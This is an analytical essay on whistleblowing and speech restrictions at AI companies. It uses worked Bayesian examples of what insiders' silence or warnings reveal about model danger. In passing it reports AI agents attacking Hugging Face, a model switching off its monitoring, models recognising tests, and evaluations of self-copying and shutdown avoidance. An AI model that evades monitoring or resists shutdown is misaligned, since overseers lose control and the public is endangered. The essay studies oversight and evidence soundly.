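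People also recognise harassment and fraud more easily than an uncertain future danger. A worker knows when her manager has harassed her, and an accountant can check invoices against deliveries. But a researcher who thinks the next model will escape human control may be wrong, and she knows that capable colleagues disagree with her. Removing the legal risk would not remove her doubt, so a similar law might increase such warnings less. It could have a larger effect on people like the tester, who have a definite result and mainly fear the consequences.

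Pay and job prospects could make AI researchers either more or less willing to speak out than most people who write reviews on Glassdoor. AI researchers often have savings, and rival companies compete to hire them, so losing a job may hurt them less. But much of their pay is in equity, and a disclosure that delays a release could cost their colleagues money too, whereas a complaint about one abusive manager rarely threatens the whole workforce's pay. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that staff may censor themselves when a model's release or a rise in the company's value rewards everyone.

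There are also few leading AI companies, and one specialist told GAO that being shut out of a whole field is worse than retaliation by a single employer. In 30 whistleblower cases from many industries, Beri and Baker found harm to the person's career in 43–57%. There are only a handful of named cases in AI so far. Of the six people AIWI followed, three had started organisations working on AI accountability, one still worked for the company where they had raised concerns, and one had won in court but could not find work.

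### What AI employees know about reporting

A law can encourage people to report only if they know about it or ask a lawyer. Specialists interviewed by GAO said employees are more willing to report when they know which channels exist and trust them to be confidential.

*Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* describes interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting system. One insider it quotes said, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures". Such interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people with complaints may be more willing to take part.

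Companies could do more to inform their staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave zero points for whistleblowing training to all eight companies it assessed. Only three received any points for explicitly protecting people who report breaches of the company's own safety framework. Some of the zeros may reflect gaps in what companies had published rather than in what they do internally.

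Fear is also hard to measure, but anonymous reporting is a clue to it. Between March 2025 and February 2026, AIWI counted sixteen cases in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's older cases had reported anonymously. The comparison is loose because the older cases often unfolded over years, and some of the recent insiders may still give their names.

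AIWI has also been running an anonymous survey of staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, which was still open in June 2026. It asks what concerns staff have, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they know about. Every question is optional, including the one about where they work. AIWI includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to keep out impostors. It can't correct as easily for the missing answers of employees who are too nervous to fill in a survey about whistleblowing, though those answers would matter most.

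## What outsiders can conclude from insiders' silence and warnings

When the staff of an AI company say nothing about a new model, outsiders can't tell from the silence alone whether the staff have nothing to report or are afraid to speak. How much the silence should reassure outsiders depends on how likely the staff would have been to speak up if they had seen a danger.

### What silence is worth

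Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates about real companies.

If 300 of 1,000 new models have a serious danger that only the developer's staff could notice, someone who knows nothing else about one of these models should put the probability that it is dangerous at 0.30. Statisticians call this starting figure the prior.

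Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that staff are free to speak. Suppose also that they warn the public about 80% of the dangerous models and raise false alarms about 20% of the safe ones. They then say nothing about 60 dangerous models and 560 safe ones, so silence lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 0.30 to 60/620, or about 0.10.

Now suppose that contracts and fear make all warnings four times rarer. Staff warn about only 20% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones, and keep quiet about 240 dangerous models and 665 safe ones. Silence now lowers the probability only to 240 out of 905, or about 0.27, so it tells outsiders almost nothing. Bayes' rule gives the same result as a formula, in which the vertical bar means "given":

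P(danger | silence) = P(silence | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(silence) = 0.80 × 0.30 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 0.27

An outsider who doesn't know about the restrictions will do the first calculation and still put the probability of danger at 0.10. He will expect about 88 of the 905 silent models to be dangerous, when 240 of them are. An official who inspects a company whenever she puts the probability of danger above 0.15 will not inspect this one, though she would have if she had known what its staff had signed. Secret and publicly known restrictions both deprive the public of warnings, but a secret one, like the clause in OpenAI's exit agreements, also makes silence falsely reassuring.

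Since the OpenAI documents came out, many outsiders presumably suspect restrictions without knowing whether a given company has them. Someone who thinks staff are equally likely to be free or restricted should put the probability of danger at about 0.20 after hearing no warnings. This is unfair to a company whose staff are free to speak, because their silence should lower the figure to 0.10, and it gives the company a good reason to publish its contracts.

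Even employees who are free to speak can warn only about dangers they have noticed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that finding no risks in testing doesn't imply that the risks are low, because flaws often escape detection, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. It also finds that models more often recognise when they are being tested. If staff miss so much that they warn about only half of the dangerous models, their silence lowers the probability of danger to about 0.21, even with no speech restrictions.

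### What a warning is worth

When staff are free to speak, 240 of their 380 warnings concern dangerous models, so a warning raises the probability of danger to about 0.63. Under the restrictions, 60 of 95 warnings do, which gives the same probability. A warning's strength as evidence depends on how much more likely it is when a model is dangerous than when it is safe. That ratio is four to one in both settings because the restrictions suppress true and false warnings in the same proportion.

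But people with weak grounds for a warning may be the first to stay silent when speaking is risky. If the restrictions cut false alarms to 2% of the safe models, 60 of the remaining 74 warnings are correct, so a warning raises the probability of danger to about 0.81.

| Setting | Warnings about the 300 dangerous models | False alarms about the 700 safe models | Probability of danger after a warning | Probability of danger after silence |
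|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff free to speak | 240 | 140 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Restrictions cut both kinds of warning equally | 60 | 35 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Restrictions cut false alarms more | 60 | 14 | 0.81 | 0.26 |

The extra credibility is expensive, since 240 dangerous models now go without a warning instead of 60.

Daniel Kokotajlo gave this kind of costly signal when he risked his vested equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI. That is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but sincere people can be wrong. Speaking out can also bring rewards. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, but adds that these don't invalidate the warnings. This is a fair point about someone as famous as Jacob Coxon has become, but an anonymous source gets none of these rewards.

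Restrictions could also make the remaining warnings less credible, since a confidentiality agreement stops employees from sharing test results but not from voicing general fears. If an agreement halved the share of dangerous models that prompt a warning to 40%, and safe models still prompted false alarms 20% of the time, a warning would raise the probability of danger only to about 0.46. It isn't clear which effect is stronger at AI companies. The studies of state NDA laws mostly measured how much criticism appeared, and offer little evidence of how much of it was true.

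The example also treats a company's staff as one person. In a company of 1,000 people, if each has a 1 in 500 chance of going public with an unfounded fear, the chance that at least one will is about 86%. So a resignation in alarm from a large company is, by itself, weak evidence of danger. It matters more whether the person was in a position to know, what exactly they describe, and whether colleagues who saw the same thing agree.

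### A hundred warnings from one source

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Two employees examine separate evidence about each model, and each employee would warn about 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. They would both warn about 192 dangerous models and 28 safe ones, so two warnings raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 0.3 to about 0.87. A hundred warnings, each based on separate evidence, would leave practically no doubt.

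Now suppose that a hundred employees rely on the same internal test report, which is alarming for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. If the report is alarming, they all warn, and otherwise none of them do. The probability stays at 0.63 after the first warning, because outsiders can then predict the other 99. In practice the additional warnings raise it slightly, because a hundred people are less likely than one to have misread the report.

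Two days after Coxon's resignation post, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) listed nine AI experts who warned that AI could kill everyone soon, and credited his post with prompting others to speak. Even if the post prompted them to speak, they may have reached their conclusions independently and waited for someone else to go first.

It would matter more if the beliefs themselves had a shared origin. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* objects that the frightening probabilities come from one niche community. According to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*, the idea that AI could wipe out humanity has long circulated among researchers, helped by Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the forum LessWrong. Outsiders can read the book and the forum too, so a warning that rests on them contains no inside information, even when an insider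 gives it.

The people who signed the July 2026 statement worked at several companies with different models, so they can't all have been relying on one test. But several of them mentioned the same incident, the attack on Hugging Face, which was already public. Outsiders can't tell how many separate observations the signatures are based on. Signatories could help, without revealing any secrets, by stating whether their concern comes from something they saw themselves, from colleagues or from published work.

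It also helps to know whether an insider who gives a warning has changed their mind. Someone who has warned of catastrophe for ten years would probably have warned this year too, whatever the latest model did. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* quotes a statement in which he said he "now" believed there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The word "now" suggests that he had changed his mind, which makes his statement more informative than a repeated warning. However, he had only just joined the board, so what changed his mind was probably not something OpenAI shows its directors.

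### Whether restrictions decide what people agree on

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 warned in a letter that if insiders can't sound the alarm or work with outsiders, "we are all at greater risk that something truly catastrophic will happen" (The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*).

Their case has some support. Much of what developers learn from internal tests remains undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Other facts come out late, as happened with Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India. In October 2026, KJZZ reported that OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' activities over recent months and notifying the organisations whose systems they had affected. Those organisations may not have known that anything had happened until OpenAI notified them.

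Some sceptics also complain that they haven't seen the kind of evidence that confidentiality agreements keep insiders from sharing. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian summary of BBC reporting, says the BBC spoke to people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated because he gave no details or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. If lack of evidence is these critics' real objection, evidence from insiders is more likely to persuade them than another resignation.

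But experts also disagree about evidence that everyone can see. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) is based on an interview with LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, after the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents with rogue agents. A few weeks earlier, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, had told the BBC that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Neither man would have learned anything new about those incidents if restrictions on employees had been lifted.

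Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers of AI. NDTV recalls that in the same year the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Few people are better placed to warn the public, but three years later there was still no consensus on the danger. This suggests that insiders' warnings don't settle the question. It is weaker support for the claim that insiders' evidence wouldn't settle it either, because these statements were only warnings.

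An experiment from spring 2023 suggests that even long discussion may not settle disagreements about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The participants spent eight weeks reading the same background material and discussing it with each other. The worried group's median forecast ended at 20% and the sceptical group's at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other, although each could summarise the other's arguments well.

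The two groups differed partly in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. A leaked test result would do little to resolve this difference. But the study was small and took place three years before the Hugging Face attack, so participants had much less evidence of AI systems getting out of control.

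The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the difficulties of managing AI risk into four groups: gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers have and others lack, market failures, and slow or poorly coordinated institutions. Restrictions on employee speech mainly affect the second. Letting employees talk would not fill the gaps in scientific understanding, because even researchers inside the companies can't reliably explain why a model produces a particular output.

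### Who speaks, and who believes them

The public hears from an unrepresentative selection of insiders. People who think AI is safe have no reason to resign over it, and people who already fear it may be drawn to safety work. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs an AI safety company, told the BBC that staff had not woken up the previous week to the thought that AI would kill everyone, Mesazhi reports. He described experts' views as much more nuanced than the public debate. Selection can also lead the public to underestimate insiders' concern, since worried employees may stay quiet for fear of losing their jobs or equity.

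Insiders may also lack the expertise their claims require. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. But he thinks that technical staff have no special knowledge of how wars work or how hard it would be to kill every human, and that Coxon has not made his argument explicit. His objection about expertise seems right for forecasts of extinction, which depend on far more than machine learning, but it is weaker against claims about how a model behaved in a test.

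Some of the distrust is political. Marcus describes a thread that, without real evidence, portrayed Coxon as a Democratic operative. Talking Points Memo worries that critics on the left reflexively disbelieve the warnings. Ghaffary writes that people have also often dismissed technology leaders' dire predictions as attempts to advertise their products or obtain favorable regulation.

Big Technology argues that the warnings are unlikely to be marketing, because they led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as the companies needed rapid growth. Marcus replies, in effect, that investors put in billions more each time someone predicts the end of the world. Those investors may have been betting on the technology, but the September warnings evidently did not stop Anthropic from going public. The marketing theory explains chief executives' warnings better than those of a departing researcher.

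Someone who believes that insiders would be equally likely to sound the alarm whether or not the danger was real should, by Bayes' rule, ignore their warnings. The likelihood ratio is one to one, so the probability of danger stays at 0.30 however many employees speak. Making it safer to give warnings would not change this person's mind, but evidence that doesn't depend on insiders' honesty might.

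Others reject the question. Prospect argues that the real problem is how the industry has framed the debate, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments how little attention sceptics get as experts. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" will distract from governing existing technology. Proof that agents can escape a test might not change his priorities. But employees also have evidence about present harms, such as the effect on jobs, and the same confidentiality agreements cover it.

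Restrictions on employees' speech therefore probably matter most for agreement about particular facts, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon or whether a company skipped a test. They matter much less for agreement about the risk of human extinction, which people dispute mainly for other reasons.

### What could move a sceptic

A disclosure should change a sceptic's mind if it reports a result that would be very unlikely if he were right. In the tester's biological weapons trials, for example, the model gave usable help 8 times out of 20. A sceptic who thinks it does so at most 5% of the time would expect no more than about one success in 20 trials. If he is right, the chance of eight or more is at most about 3 in a million, so he can't put the result down to luck.

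The sceptic could still object that she counted harmless answers as usable, or that she ran 200 trials and reported the worst 20. To answer him, she would have to disclose every trial and explain how she graded the answers. She could keep the dangerous prompts from the public and let a specialist he trusts examine them privately and repeat the test, so that they would be arguing about her method rather than her motives.

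It also helps if both sides agree beforehand what would count as evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants to find questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would make the sceptics more worried. But the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the two sides, which was more than 20 percentage points, by only about 1 point.

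That change is small because many steps lie between one finding and a catastrophe. If the engineer from the earlier example published her logs of the model switching off its monitoring, and outsiders could rerun the sessions, Fraser might take more seriously the idea that models pursue dangerous goals. Marcus would still want to know how such behaviour could lead to human extinction, which no log could show.

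Governments may be able to act without convincing him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting for conclusive proof may leave society exposed. The engineer's logs could justify requiring companies to monitor their internal models, even to officials who think extinction is far-fetched.

Sceptics will also care who produces the evidence. According to Mesazhi, more than 100 people who work in AI signed a letter asking for evaluators who are independent of the companies. If an evaluator had to publish every result, sceptics could not suspect it of reporting only alarming findings. And if it reported that it had looked for a danger and found none, that would be more informative to outsiders than silence.
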